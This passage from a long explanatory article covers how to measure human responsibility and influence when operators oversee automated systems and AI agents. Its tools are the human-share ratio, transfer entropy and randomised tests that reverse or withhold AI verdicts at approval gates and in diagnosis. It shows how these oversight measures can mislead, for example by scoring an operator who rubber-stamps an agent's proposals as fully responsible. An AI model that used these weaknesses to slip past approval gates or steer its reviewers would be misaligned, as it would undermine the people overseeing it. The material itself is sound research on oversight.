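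|---|---|
| More than three times as high | Close to 0 |
| More than twice as high | Below 20% |
| Equal, both strong | 40–60% |
| Equal, both weak | 60–80% |
| Less than a third as high | Close to 100% |

The human share is higher when the operator and the machine are both weak, because a weak machine's advice is of little use and the operator does better relying on their own observations, even though those are poor. Decisions can therefore be bad even when the human share is high.

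The human share also depends on whether the operator and the designers want the same thing. Designers who mainly fear missing a target will set the machine to report one on slight evidence, while an operator who mainly fears killing civilians will require much more evidence. When the machine's sensitivity was three times the operator's and both required similar amounts of evidence, the human share was below 10%. When the amounts of evidence they required differed more than tenfold, the share rose to 40–50%, because the machine's reports were less useful to the operator.

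The calculation gives the same share whether the weapon fires only if the operator authorises it or fires unless the operator aborts. An ideal operator makes the same choice either way, and the model leaves out time, so it cannot represent an operator who is too slow to abort. But when Saad and Meyer (2025) ran a detection experiment with 400 people for *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, participants tended to contribute less to the outcome when they supervised a machine that made the decisions than when the machine only advised them.

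### What people contributed, and what they felt

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model's predictions on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played quality inspectors in a factory where 40% of the items were defective. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. A classification system marked each item red for defective or green for intact, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Students gained one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective item.

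The experimenters set the students' sensitivity by varying how much the two ranges of length overlapped, giving half the students a sensitivity of 1 and the other half 2.3. Every student worked with two systems, one with a sensitivity of 1 and the other with 2.3, and made 100 decisions with each. The experimenters treated the first 50 as practice and calculated the measured share from the rest. Afterwards the students rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it. Their felt responsibility is the average of these ratings, scored so that a higher number means a larger personal contribution.

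| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction is far off in the second row, where weak students worked with a strong system. The predicted share of 12% corresponds to contradicting the system about once in 50 decisions, and the measured share of 46% corresponds to about five times in 50. These extra contradictions made the results worse. The students' decisions had a combined sensitivity of 2.0, below the system's own 2.3, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability compared with the system's.

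A skilled student making the best use of the same system would also have contradicted it about five times in 50, which gives a human share of 47%. That student's decisions would have had a combined sensitivity of 3.0. The measure therefore gives almost the same score to a person who improves the system's results and a person who makes them worse.

In a second experiment, 30 other students, all with a sensitivity of 1, used two systems with a sensitivity of 2.3. One was set to suit the students' payoffs. The other flagged almost anything suspicious, so it caught 99.6% of the defective items but also flagged 65% of the intact ones. As the model predicted, the students relied less on the second system. The predicted human share rose from 12% with the first system to 73% with the second, and the measured share rose from 43% to 85%. The human share rose because the second system was less helpful,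 and the combined sensitivity of the students' decisions fell from 2.0 to 1.0.

Across the six conditions in both experiments, the average measured share correlated at 0.98 with the prediction. This is strong evidence that the model ranks situations correctly, but weaker evidence that it predicts the size of the share, since the lowest measured share was 43% where the predicted share was 12%. Felt responsibility also followed the measured share, with a correlation of 0.94 between the averages, but it depended more on how good people thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. An operator who wrongly believes that a system is poor may therefore feel more responsible for its results than their logged contribution would justify.

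### Judging one past decision

After an accident, investigators want to know about one decision, and a single decision has no distribution from which to calculate entropy. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) keeps the original ratio for a long record of similar past decisions and adds two measures for a single event: the human's share of the information behind the decision, and how reasonable the chosen action was.

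For the share of information, they compare three estimates of the probability that something is wrong: one from the machine's report alone, one from the operator's own observation alone, and one that combines both correctly. If the combined estimate is far from the machine's and close to the operator's, most of the information came from the operator. With D for the distance between two estimates, from 0 for identical ones to 1 for ones with no overlap,

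information share = D(combined, machine) ÷ [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, operator)]

In their worked example, 20% of cases are real signals, and the machine, which has better sensitivity than the operator, reports a signal. Based on that report alone, the probability of a signal would be 72%. The operator has seen strong evidence against a signal, and based on that evidence alone, the probability would be 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. The distances are about 0.58 and 0.16, and the operator's share of the information is 79%. The operator dismisses the report, and the signal turns out to be real.

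To judge that decision, Douer and Meyer compare its expected payoff with that of the best available action:

reasonableness = e^(expected payoff of the action taken − expected payoff of the best action)

A correct decision earns 10 points, a false acceptance loses 10, and a missed signal loses 20. At a probability of 8%, accepting the signal has an expected payoff of −8.4 and rejecting it has one of +7.6. Rejecting was the best action, so its reasonableness is 1, even though it led to the worst outcome. Someone who made the same choice on the same evidence would be wrong 8% of the time.

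Separating the quality of a decision from its result is useful, but the reasonableness score depends on the units of the payoffs. In the example, accepting the signal scores practically 0. If the investigators recorded the same payoffs in units ten times as large, the gap of 16 points would become 1.6, and accepting would score 0.20. The evidence and the stakes would be unchanged, so investigators need to justify their choice of scale before using the score to compare cases.

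Investigators would also have to quantify what the operator saw. Douer and Meyer suggest applying their measures to the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. Investigators would need to know how often such warnings were right, how well employees could detect fraud unaided, and what each kind of mistake would cost. Without those figures, they could easily overestimate in hindsight how convincing the warning was.

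### Changing operators and the Responsibility Cliff

The original ratio assumes that the joint system is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time, and ergodic, meaning that a long enough record shows its typical behaviour. Learning and fatigue violate the first assumption. Suppose an operator follows all of the machine's answers in the morning and 80% of them in the afternoon, with yes and no equally common throughout. The human share is 0 in the morning and 0.72 in the afternoon, an average of 0.36. Over the whole day, the operator follows 90% of the answers, so an analyst who pools the data gets a share of 0.47. The pooled figure is higher than the average because pooling treats the change between morning and afternoon as unpredictability within each decision.

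Douer and Meyer recommend calculating the share repeatedly, or only over periods when behaviour is steady. But over a short period, a single decision can noticeably change the share. In 50 decisions, with the machine's answers evenly split, contradicting the machine once raises the share from 0 to 0.12.

In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2023) model decisions in which conditions change as the event unfolds. Their model uses causation strength, which concerns how strongly a cause affects its result, and they apply it to a choice between two categories. They derive the human's causal responsibility from whether the machine would move the person away from their original position. The machine has a major influence only with certain combinations of human and machine sensitivity. Its own sensitivity must be high, but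 even an excellent machine is unlikely to sway a person who is also good at the task.

Near the edge of such a combination, a small loss of human sensitivity, for example from fatigue, can sharply increase the machine's influence and reduce the human's responsibility. Saad and Meyer call this drop a "Responsibility Cliff". An operator could start a shift able to resist a wrong recommendation and finish it mostly following the machine, even though their authority and screen had not changed.

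In the older formula, the human share doesn't drop suddenly at any point in time, but it also falls faster as the operator's sensitivity declines. With the strong system and the payoffs from the student experiment, an ideal operator with a sensitivity of 2.3 has a share of 47%. At 1.65 the share is 35%, and at 1 it is 12%. The first drop of 0.65 in sensitivity reduces the share by 12 percentage points, and the second reduces it by 23. So if a test finds an operator slightly below their usual sensitivity, the tester can't tell how much influence the operator has lost without also knowing how good the machine is.

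### Coin tosses, constant proposals and excellent machines

An operator who decides every case by tossing a coin has a human share of 1. The machine's answer doesn't help predict the coin toss, so H(X|Y) equals H(X), and all of that uncertainty counts as the operator's. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends has a share of 0, because their choices are perfectly predictable from the recommendation. Both scores are calculated correctly. The ratio measures how independent the choice is of the machine's output, and a choice can be independent without involving any judgement.

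Approval gates cause a different failure. A coding agent that stops for permission always recommends going ahead. Because this recommendation, Y, never varies, knowing it removes no uncertainty about the outcome, and the human share is 1 however rarely the operator objects. The careful reviewer and the random reviewer with the same 97.4% approval rate would both score 1, as would a reviewer who rejected one action in 1,000. For a reviewer who rejected nothing, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

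An analyst could make Y vary by recording more about each proposal, but the result then depends on how much detail they record. Take the operator who approved 45 of 50 file edits and 5 of 50 commands:

| What Y records | Human share |
|---|---|
| Only that the agent made a proposal | 1 |
| Whether it was an edit or a command | 0.47 |
| The exact text, different every time | 0 |

In the last row, each text appears only once, so within that log the text completely determines the response. The operator did the same thing in all three rows. Comparing the shares of two operators, or of one operator in two different months, makes sense only if the analyst decides in advance how to describe the proposals and has enough cases of each kind.

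The measure also gives low scores to people who are right to trust a machine. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an Israeli dairy with 30 milk containers. When a sensor reports that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. An electrical fault makes about one alert in 4,000 false, and flushing a container that still holds milk ruins the milk. Operators can usually remember when each container was last filled, and they estimated that their own judgement was right 90% of the time.

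Even when the operator thinks an alert is false, the container is empty in 99.8% of cases. Checking means leaving the control room for 15 minutes and climbing a ladder, and an unnecessary check costs 750 shekels in lost production. A wrong flush costs 5,040 shekels. For an alert the operator doubts, the expected cost of checking is therefore about 748 shekels, compared with 11 for flushing without checking. On these figures a sensible operator always follows the alert, so the human share is exactly 0, the same as for an operator who pressed the button without looking at the screen.

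The researchers described a scenario to five employees in which an operator obeyed a false alert and lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the response was mostly correct and assigned little responsibility. The shift supervisor called it wrong and held the operator fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave ratings similar to the supervisor's. In another scenario, an operator doubted a true alert and went to check. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the delay. Douer and colleagues treat these answers as anecdotal, but they show how an organisation could blame the same operator for obeying one alert and for checking another.

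An operator can add value even when the human share is near 0. Suppose the dairy installed a camera in each container, so that the operator could check doubtful alerts at almost no cost. The operator would catch about 90% of the false alerts and save nine out of ten batches that would otherwise be ruined. But if alerts and all-clears were equally common, the human share would rise from 0 to only about 0.002, because the operator would still follow nearly every alert. The share depends on how often the operator departs from the machine, not on how much each departure is worth.

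### What the ratio can still tell a designer

For designers, the most useful version is the share an ideal operator would have, which they can estimate before anyone uses the system. If that share is 12%, the organisation should not expect an operator to correct many of the machine's mistakes, however much authority it gives them. Douer and Meyer argue that people contribute substantially only when they have something the machine lacks, such as independent information or a better ability to choose actions. Designers can use the calculation to compare ways of giving operators such an advantage, but they should also count the harm each option would prevent, as the dairy example shows.

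Estimating the human share requires the sensitivities of the operator and the system, the frequency of faults and the cost of each kind of error. Douer and Meyer suggest varying the uncertain inputs to see how much the estimate changes, and note that the ratio of the two sensitivities may be enough to narrow the range. If the share stays below 20% across all plausible values, the designer does not need an exact figure to see that the operator's contribution will be small.

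Evaluators can also compare the measured share with the ideal one when the machine's answers vary and an audit has established which were right. In the student experiment, the measured share was 46% and the ideal was 12%, which showed that people were contradicting a machine they should have followed. A measured share far below the ideal would suggest that operators have useful information of their own but are deferring to the machine instead of using it.

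## Influence over time in both directions

The human share compares each decision with the machine output just before it. It doesn't measure how an operator's decision changes what the system proposes one or even twenty steps later. To measure influence in both directions, an analyst needs a time-ordered record of decisions and outputs, and a way to calculate how much each party's past actions affect the other's next one.

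### Granger causality and transfer entropy

The economist Clive Granger proposed a test of this kind in 1969. One series Granger-causes a second if the pasts of both predict the second's next value better than the second's past alone. The usual version fits two forecasting models, one with only the second series' past and one with both pasts, and compares their errors. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result depends on what else the analyst recorded. Adding a third series to both models can make the improvement disappear.

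Those forecasting models are usually linear, which suits prices better than a log of edits and rejections. Transfer entropy applies the same idea to any kind of event, by measuring uncertainty in bits instead of forecasting error. The transfer entropy from a source X to a target Y is

T(X→Y) = H(yₜ | y⁻) − H(yₜ | y⁻, x⁻)

Here yₜ is the target's next move, y⁻ is its last k moves, and x⁻ is the source's last l moves. The first term is the uncertainty about the next move for someone who knows only the target's own past. The second is the uncertainty that remains once that person also knows the source's past. Written out in probabilities, the formula is

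T(X→Y) = Σ p(yₜ, y⁻, x⁻) log₂ [ p(yₜ | y⁻, x⁻) ÷ p(yₜ | y⁻) ]

The fraction compares two forecasts of the same move. If knowing the source's past doubles the probability of the move that happened, the logarithm is 1 bit. The sum averages this logarithm over every combination of moves, weighted by how often each occurs. When the variables are Gaussian (follow bell curves), transfer entropy and Granger causality are equivalent, as *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) notes.

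Suppose a coding agent proposes either small or large changes, and the operator accepts half of the small ones and half of the large ones. The next proposal is large half the time after an acceptance and one time in ten after a rejection, regardless of the previous proposal's size. Overall, 30% of proposals are large, so the uncertainty about the next proposal's size is 0.88 bits given only the agent's past proposals. If the operator's last response is also known, the uncertainty is 1 bit after an acceptance and 0.47 bits after a rejection, an average of 0.73 bits. The transfer entropy from operator to agent is the difference between 0.88 and 0.73, or 0.15 bits per step.

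Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2022), in *Consensus between Epistemic Agents is Difficult*, combine the two directions into one number:

net index = [T(operator→system) − T(system→operator)] ÷ [T(operator→system) + T(system→operator)]

The index is 1 if information flows only from the operator to the system, −1 if it flows only from the system to the operator, and 0 if the two flows are equal. By convention, it is also 0 if both flows are zero. Flows of 0.15 bits from the operator and 0.05 bits back give an index of 0.5, but so do flows of 0.015 and 0.005 bits, so the index means little unless the analyst also reports the two flows.

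### Origins in the study of two-way communication

Hans Marko developed the underlying theory in the 1960s to describe communication between two parties who each act partly independently. He divided the uncertainty about each party's next move into the part explained by the other's past moves and the rest, which he called free information. In the example above, the agent's 0.88 bits of uncertainty consist of 0.15 explained by the operator's past moves and 0.73 of free information. Marko applied the theory to the recorded actions of two monkeys and, as Tsur and colleagues recount, found two patterns. In the "dictator" pattern, one monkey had both more free information and more influence over the other. In the "hero" pattern, the two had about the same free information, but one still influenced the other more.

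James Massey built on this work in 1990 with directed information, which adds up what the source's record contributes to predicting the target at each step, including the current one. Massey's conservation law connects it to ordinary mutual information. With P for the whole record of proposals and R for the whole record of responses,

I(P;R) = I(P→R) + I(earlier R→P)

The law divides mutual information, which has no direction, into two directed parts. It fits an approval gate well because each response comes after the proposal in the same row of the log and before the proposal in the next row. Transfer entropy uses only earlier steps, so applying it to such a log row by row leaves out the operator's reaction to the current proposal, which is probably the strongest link in the loop. The analyst can avoid this by using directed information to measure influence from proposals to responses, or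 by giving proposals and responses separate time steps.

Thomas Schreiber introduced transfer entropy under that name in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000). *Characterizing Multivariate Information Flows* (2012) describes it as a subset of Marko's theory, while Tsur and colleagues describe it as a version of directed information with limited memory. Schreiber wanted a measure that would distinguish an exchange of information from a shared history. In one system he simulated, neighbouring sites settled into a regular alternation. Their mutual information was 1 bit and their transfer entropy was zero, which he considered correct because the sites were producing no new information.

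By the same reasoning, transfer entropy is zero in both directions for the agent that alternated between small changes and large rewrites while its operator alternated between accepting and rejecting. Every move by either party depended on the other's last move, but transfer entropy misses this because each series is perfectly predictable from its own past.

### A system that copies its operator

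A simpler case shows how far the measure can depart from authority. At each step an operator gives one of two instructions, and at the next step the system carries it out. Someone who knows the system's past already knows the operator's earlier instructions, and is uncertain only about whether the last one was different. Someone who also sees the last instruction has no uncertainty at all. The transfer entropy from operator to system is therefore the uncertainty about whether the operator changed the instruction:

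| Chance that the instruction changes at each step | Operator to system (bits per step) | System to operator | Net index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (a fair coin toss) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 by convention |

The reverse flow is zero because the system's record only repeats old instructions, which are already in the operator's own record.

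The operator's authority is the same in every row, since the system would obey a new instruction at any step. Yet the flow falls by 92% between the first row and the third, only because the operator changes the instruction less often. An organisation that treated falling transfer entropy as a loss of control would raise a false alarm when an operator stopped experimenting and settled on a good instruction.

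It helps somewhat to divide the flow by the uncertainty about the system's behaviour that remains when only its past is known. The result is 1 in the first three rows, because the operator's instructions account for all of that uncertainty. But when the instruction changes once in a hundred steps, an estimate from a 1,000-step log depends on only about ten changes. If the instruction never changes, the result is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

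### From a log to an estimate

The analyst first decides what counts as a move. For a coding agent, this could be the kind of action (edit, test, deletion). For the operator, it could be an acceptance, a rejection without a note, a rejection with one, or an interruption. Automatic acceptances need their own code. The choice of codes limits what influence the analyst can find. If an operator's notes change how the agent edits a file, but not whether it edits or runs a command, the analyst will find no influence in a log that codes actions only as "edit" or "command".

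The next choice is the time step, which can reverse the result. One step per proposal suits an approval gate, while an operator who watches and occasionally interrupts may need steps of fixed length. Sowinski and colleagues simulated two linked processes and found that, over a wide range of settings, the sign of the net index depended on how often an observer sampled them. They also examined monthly records of carbon dioxide and temperature from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. Temperature appeared to influence carbon dioxide more than the reverse with histories shorter than four months, and less with histories longer than six months. Analysts should therefore fix the step before they see the results, and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

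Using too short a history can also make an operator appear to influence an agent when they don't. Suppose an agent repeats the cycle of edit, edit, test regardless of what the operator does, and the operator always comments during the first edit after a test. If the analyst uses only one past step, an edit could precede either another edit or a test, and whether the operator commented shows which comes next. The transfer entropy from operator to agent is then 0.67 bits. With two past steps of the agent's own record, the cycle is fully predictable and the transfer entropy is zero.

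Longer histories need much more data. With two kinds of move for each party and one past step of each, there are 8 combinations to count. With five past steps there are 2,048, and if each party also has five kinds of move, there are almost 49 million. *Information-theoretic analysis of the directional influence between cellular processes* (2017) warns that this growth rules out long histories in practice. Schreiber suggests using only one past step of the source for most computations. *Empirical Discovery of Multi-Scale Transfer of Information in Dynamical Systems* (2025) instead describes an algorithm that searches for the past steps that add the most information and uses only those.

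When there are only a few categories, analysts can estimate the probabilities by counting. For distances, times and other continuous measurements, they can train a model to predict the next value with and without the source's past. Estimates from counts tend to be too high because, in a short log, some pattern in the source's past will appear to help prediction by chance. Analysts therefore compare these estimates with estimates from shuffled data.

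Influence is harder to measure in text, because operators rarely write the same note twice. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses a language model to forecast messages. The model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) of a person's next message, first with the other person's recent messages and then without them. The average difference between the logarithms of these probabilities is the transfer entropy, in bits per token.

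Goodall and colleagues block only the new message's attention to the other person's messages (attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text). They leave the messages in place because deleting them would also change how the model reads the replies to them. The measure can miss earlier influence, because once the writer has repeated the other person's idea in a reply, the idea counts as part of the writer's own past. The values also depend on the language model, so they are comparable only across conversations scored with the same one.

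### Robots that respond to people

If transfer entropy captures something real about cooperation, a machine that responds more to its partner should get different results. Jiang, Croft and Burke (2026), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with a game in which two players walk towards each other from opposite ends of a corridor. Each player is randomly assigned a goal of meeting or passing the other, and neither knows the other's goal. The researchers trained some software agents with an extra reward for transfer entropy from the other player's past moves to the agent's own next move, and trained others with a penalty for it. They could read the probability of every move from the agent itself, so they did not need to estimate transfer entropy from a log.

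In simulations where both agents had the same goal, two ordinary agents succeeded in 63.5% of rounds. Two responsive agents succeeded in 91.7%. Two agents trained to resist influence succeeded in 49.7%, about as often as random players.

The effect on people was much smaller. Twenty-six participants played 100 rounds on a screen against each kind of agent. When the goals matched, their odds of success with the resistant agent were 0.80 times their odds with the responsive one (p = 0.022). At that ratio, someone who succeeded in 60% of rounds with the responsive agent would succeed in about 55% with the resistant one. The responsive agent was not significantly better than the ordinary one (odds ratio 0.92, p = 0.62). In a second experiment, 21 people walked towards a physical robot for 80 rounds with each of the two specially trained agents controlling it. The odds ratio was almost the same,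 0.81, but the effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Neither experiment found a significant difference when the goals conflicted.

More influence sometimes led to worse results. In a driving simulation, Jiang, Croft and Burke rewarded a car for letting the positions and speeds of other vehicles shape its actions. The car drove faster, followed the vehicle ahead more closely and had more collisions.

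Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions*, studied how a robot's movements influence a person's. They used about 15 minutes of data from six people who chatted with an operator through a wheeled robot with a video screen. Ten times a second, the researchers recorded the robot's movement and the person's distance from it. A neural network predicted the next distance from the previous two seconds of data, with and without the robot's movements in the first 1.5 seconds. Including those movements hardly improved the predictions when the robot was turning on the spot. It helped most when the movements included the end of an approach, after which people tended to step back, or the start of a retreat, when people tended to step forward.

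These timings are plausible, but the study gives weak evidence for the method. The researchers picked out the peaks in each record of transfer entropy, and even pure noise has peaks. They described the movements that came before the peaks, but did not report how much the movements affected people.

### Flexible speakers and rigid ones

Goodall and colleagues tested their measure on 3,000 dialogues in which two speakers began with opposing views on a topic such as art or politics. A language model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the dialogues and was told to make each speaker either flexible or rigid in their thinking. A different model measured the flow in each direction, using a window of five turns. In the 2,000 dialogues that paired a flexible speaker with a rigid one, the flow averaged 0.51 bits per token from flexible to rigid and 0.45 from rigid to flexible.

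This difference is small (d = 0.18 standard deviations). If the values follow bell curves, a randomly chosen flow from a flexible speaker exceeds one from a rigid speaker only about 55% of the time. The difference was in the same direction with two other measuring models.

Goodall and colleagues found that measured influence depended reliably only on the style of the person speaking, not the style of the person replying. If the measure captured how far people give way, flexible people should have received more influence than rigid ones. One possible explanation is that a flexible speaker raises new points that the other person has to answer, while a rigid speaker repeats a position and adds little to the conversation. Knowing a new point makes the reply easier to predict, whether the reply accepts the point or rejects it in detail, so a strong flow from one speaker to another is not evidence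 of persuasion.

The dialogues also involved no influence between two parties, because one model wrote both sides of each in a single response. The experiment shows that the measure can detect a difference in style, but it cannot show how flexible people affect rigid ones.

Real conversations gave larger differences. In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, Goodall and colleagues report an average flow of 1.70 bits per token from persuader to listener and 0.05 in return. The regression table in the paper's supplement, as labelled, shows the opposite direction, so this result needs checking. Flow was weaker in conversations where persuaders told personal stories. Goodall and colleagues attribute this to the stories being self-contained, which made them little help in predicting the reply, and do not take it as a sign that the stories failed to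 persuade.

In 133 counselling sessions, the flow from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits per token in sessions that experts rated low in quality and 0.76 in those they rated high (d = 0.80). The counselling method aims to draw out the client's own reasons for change, so it is a bad sign when the client's words closely follow the therapist's. A strong flow from an AI system to an operator who is supposed to judge independently could be a similar warning, but the flow would also be strong if the operator were answering the system's questions carefully.

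### Joint effects credited to one party

In *Information Flows?* (2016), James, Barnett and Crutchfield argue that transfer entropy does not measure information flow. Their first example works like a button that switches a machine between two modes. At each step, the operator decides at random whether to press it. The next mode is the exclusive-or of the current mode and the press, so the mode changes exactly when the operator presses the button.

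The transfer entropy from operator to machine is 1 bit per step, the maximum possible. But past presses alone give no information about the next mode, and neither do past modes alone. Both records are needed to get the bit. James and colleagues conclude that it belongs to neither party, and that using transfer entropy to attribute it to the source is a mistake. In general, transfer entropy combines the information that only the source's past provides with the information that the two pasts provide jointly.

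The operator sometimes deserves this credit for control. An operator who can see the current mode can choose the next one every time, but one who has no display and presses at random has no control over which mode comes next. Both can produce the same log, with the same 1 bit.

In the second example, two people each have a switch for the same lamp, which is on when exactly one switch is up. If both set their switches at random, the transfer entropy from either person to the lamp is zero, although either could change the lamp at any step. If the analyst also takes the other person's record into account, the transfer entropy from each person is 1 bit. The total is then 2 bits, although the lamp's state carries only 1. Recording the second switch therefore reveals hidden influence, but collecting more data will not show how to divide that 1 bit between the two people.

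### Common causes

Suppose an operator and an agent both react to the same stream of random alarms, the operator immediately and the agent one step later. Each of the agent's moves then matches the operator's previous move. The log is identical to that of the system that copied coin tosses, so the measured influence from operator to agent is again 1 bit per step, even though neither is responding to the other.

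In this case, the transfer entropy falls to zero if the analyst also records the alarms and includes their past in both terms of the formula. Schreiber proposed this correction for known common causes, but it was not available for one of his examples, the recordings of a sleeping patient with breathing problems. More information flowed from heart rate to breathing than the other way, and he acknowledged that both could have been responding to something else. An operator's log has similar gaps, since it rarely includes phone calls, changes of plan or how close the deadline is.

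*On Information Transfer in Control Dynamical Systems* (Sinha and Vaidya, 2018) gives a simulated example with three variables, the first of which has no effect on the other two. Directed information from the first to the second is still above zero, because the third affects both. The paper proposes comparing the target's normal behaviour with its behaviour when the source is held constant. This requires either a reliable model of the system or the ability to hold the source constant in practice.

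### Prediction without causation

Transfer entropy measures how much knowing the source helps to predict the target. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2010) distinguishes this from how much changing the source would change the target. The paper compares the two in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on or off by a fixed rule based on their own and their neighbours' states. Transfer entropy from each cell to the next averaged 0.08 bits, or 0.19 bits when the calculation included the other neighbour. The measured effect of setting a cell's state was 0.52 bits.

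Much of the automaton was a regular, repeating background. Transfer entropy there was almost zero because each cell's past was enough to predict its next state, even though changing a neighbour's state would have changed that next state. Transfer entropy also misses the influence of an operator who never changes an instruction. A longer log helps only if the instructions in it vary, because otherwise it contains no record of how the system responds to a different instruction.

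If a log is varied enough and records all common causes, the gap between prediction and causation can be calculated exactly. As Tsur and colleagues explain, the average difference between observing one party's whole record and imposing it on that party equals the directed information flowing back to that party from the other. In the copying example this reverse flow is zero, so observing and imposing the record give the same answer. In most oversight loops the system also affects the operator, so the operator's instructions partly reflect what the system was already doing. The analyst can correct for this by calculating how the system responds at each step, given everything that came before, but only for situations that occur in the log.

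### Control that hides its own influence

An operator who controls a system well can appear to have no effect on it. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that works like a good thermostat, constantly adjusting its output to hold one quantity steady against a random disturbance. If the output is heating, the quantity is room temperature and the disturbance is the weather, the correlations over 1,000 simulated seconds were:

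| Pair | Correlation | Direct causal link |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and room temperature | 0.002 | Yes |
| Weather and room temperature | 0.043 | Yes |
| Heating and weather | −0.999 | No, only through room temperature |

Without the controller, the temperature would have varied about 23 times as much. The heating was uncorrelated with the temperature because it cancelled almost all of the weather's effect. Someone looking only at these correlations would conclude that the heating had no effect on the room.

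Transfer entropy can detect links that correlation misses, but feedback can make methods based on prediction fail too. The economist Willem Buiter showed this for Granger causality in *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy* (1984). As he summarised the result in *Granger-Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness* (1986), an effective policy instrument that follows a good feedback rule can fail to Granger-cause its target. In some of his models, the target Granger-caused the instrument instead.

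The same could happen with an operator who notices each mistake as an agent begins to make it and corrects it completely. Because the quality of the work would stay constant, the corrections would not help to predict it, while the agent's mistakes would help to predict the corrections. An analyst who compared the two flows could get a net index near −1 and conclude that the agent was steering the operator, when the operator was in full control.

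More detailed data can partly solve this problem. If the log includes the start of each mistake, the analyst can see the agent change course after the correction. Recording the disturbances also helps, because good control would produce a strong correlation between disturbances and corrections, like the −0.999 between weather and heating. But if the operator never misses a mistake, the log contains no example of what the agent does when nobody corrects it. Someone would have to withhold a correction to find out, just as turning off the heating is the surest way to learn what it does.

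## Testing influence by intervention

Withholding a correction is an intervention, in which an experimenter deliberately changes one party's behaviour and observes the other's. The same method works for any link in the loop. Choosing at random when to make the change also helps separate influence from common causes. If a coin toss decides which outputs carry a favourable machine verdict, deadlines and difficult files will be about equally common among outputs with and without one, so they can't explain a large difference in how operators respond.

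### One item with two verdicts

Suppose a second program checks each change that a coding agent proposes and reports to the reviewer whether it found a fault. To measure the checker's influence, an experimenter shows the same change to some reviewers with a favourable verdict and to others with an unfavourable one:

verdict effect = approval rate with favourable verdict − approval rate with unfavourable verdict

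Different people have to see the two versions, because a reviewer remembers a change they have already judged. Take 40 old changes, 20 good and 20 bad, that experts have already assessed. Ten reviewers judge each change, and a random five of them get the favourable verdict. The results, which are invented, might be:

| | Approved with favourable verdict | Approved with unfavourable verdict | Verdict effect |
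|---|---|---|---|
| Good changes | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| Bad changes | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

Reviewers approved three times as many bad changes when the verdict was favourable as when it was unfavourable, although they could tell good changes from bad almost equally well in both cases. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.4 with the favourable verdict and 1.5 with the unfavourable one. Their response criterion was 0.95 with the favourable verdict and −0.08 with the unfavourable one, which means they needed much more evidence to reject a change after a favourable verdict. Training them to recognise faults would not change that.

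It is reasonable for the checker's verdict to have a large effect on the reviewer's decisions if the checker is usually right, since a reviewer who ignored it would be discarding useful information. An effect of zero can be a bad sign, because a reviewer who approves everything unread would also show no effect. The test therefore needs items of known quality as well as reversed verdicts.

Reversing verdicts means showing people false ones, so old or simulated cases are safest. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* describes an experiment of this kind with chest X-rays. Each participant saw 24 recommendations, 6 of which were the opposite of the correct one. The researchers made the false ones plausible enough to need checking and did not tell participants how accurate the advice was. Reviewers who notice that a quarter of the verdicts are false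 will probably trust the rest less, so a long experiment can reduce the influence it is meant to measure.

### Withheld advice and first judgements

In live work, withholding advice is safer than falsifying it. The system still produces advice for every case, but in a random sample, say 5%, the operator decides without seeing it. The experimenter then compares how often decisions match the advice when operators saw it and when they didn't.

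*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows why it matters to include a comparison in which the advice is hidden. When doctors could see the AI's wrong diagnosis, they gave the same one in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When they could not see it, they still gave the same one in 19 of 47 (40.4%). On these numbers, most of the agreement would have happened without the advice, presumably because the same symptoms misled both the doctor and the AI, so the first figure alone would overstate the AI's influence. The 16.5-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

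*AISIM*, a study of doctors using an AI tool for diagnosis, made a similar comparison and found a clearer effect. Even when the tool's top three suggestions were all wrong, the odds that a doctor's answer matched the AI's were 3.8 times as high with the tool as without it, with a wide 95% interval of 1.6 to 8.8. If doctors without the tool matched a wrong suggestion 10% of the time, a ratio of 3.8 would mean that doctors with the tool matched it about 30% of the time.

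Withholding the agent's output works only if the operator can decide the case without it. At an approval gate, the operator needs the agent's proposal because that is what they are approving, but an experimenter can still hide parts of it, such as the agent's explanation or its statement that the change is safe.

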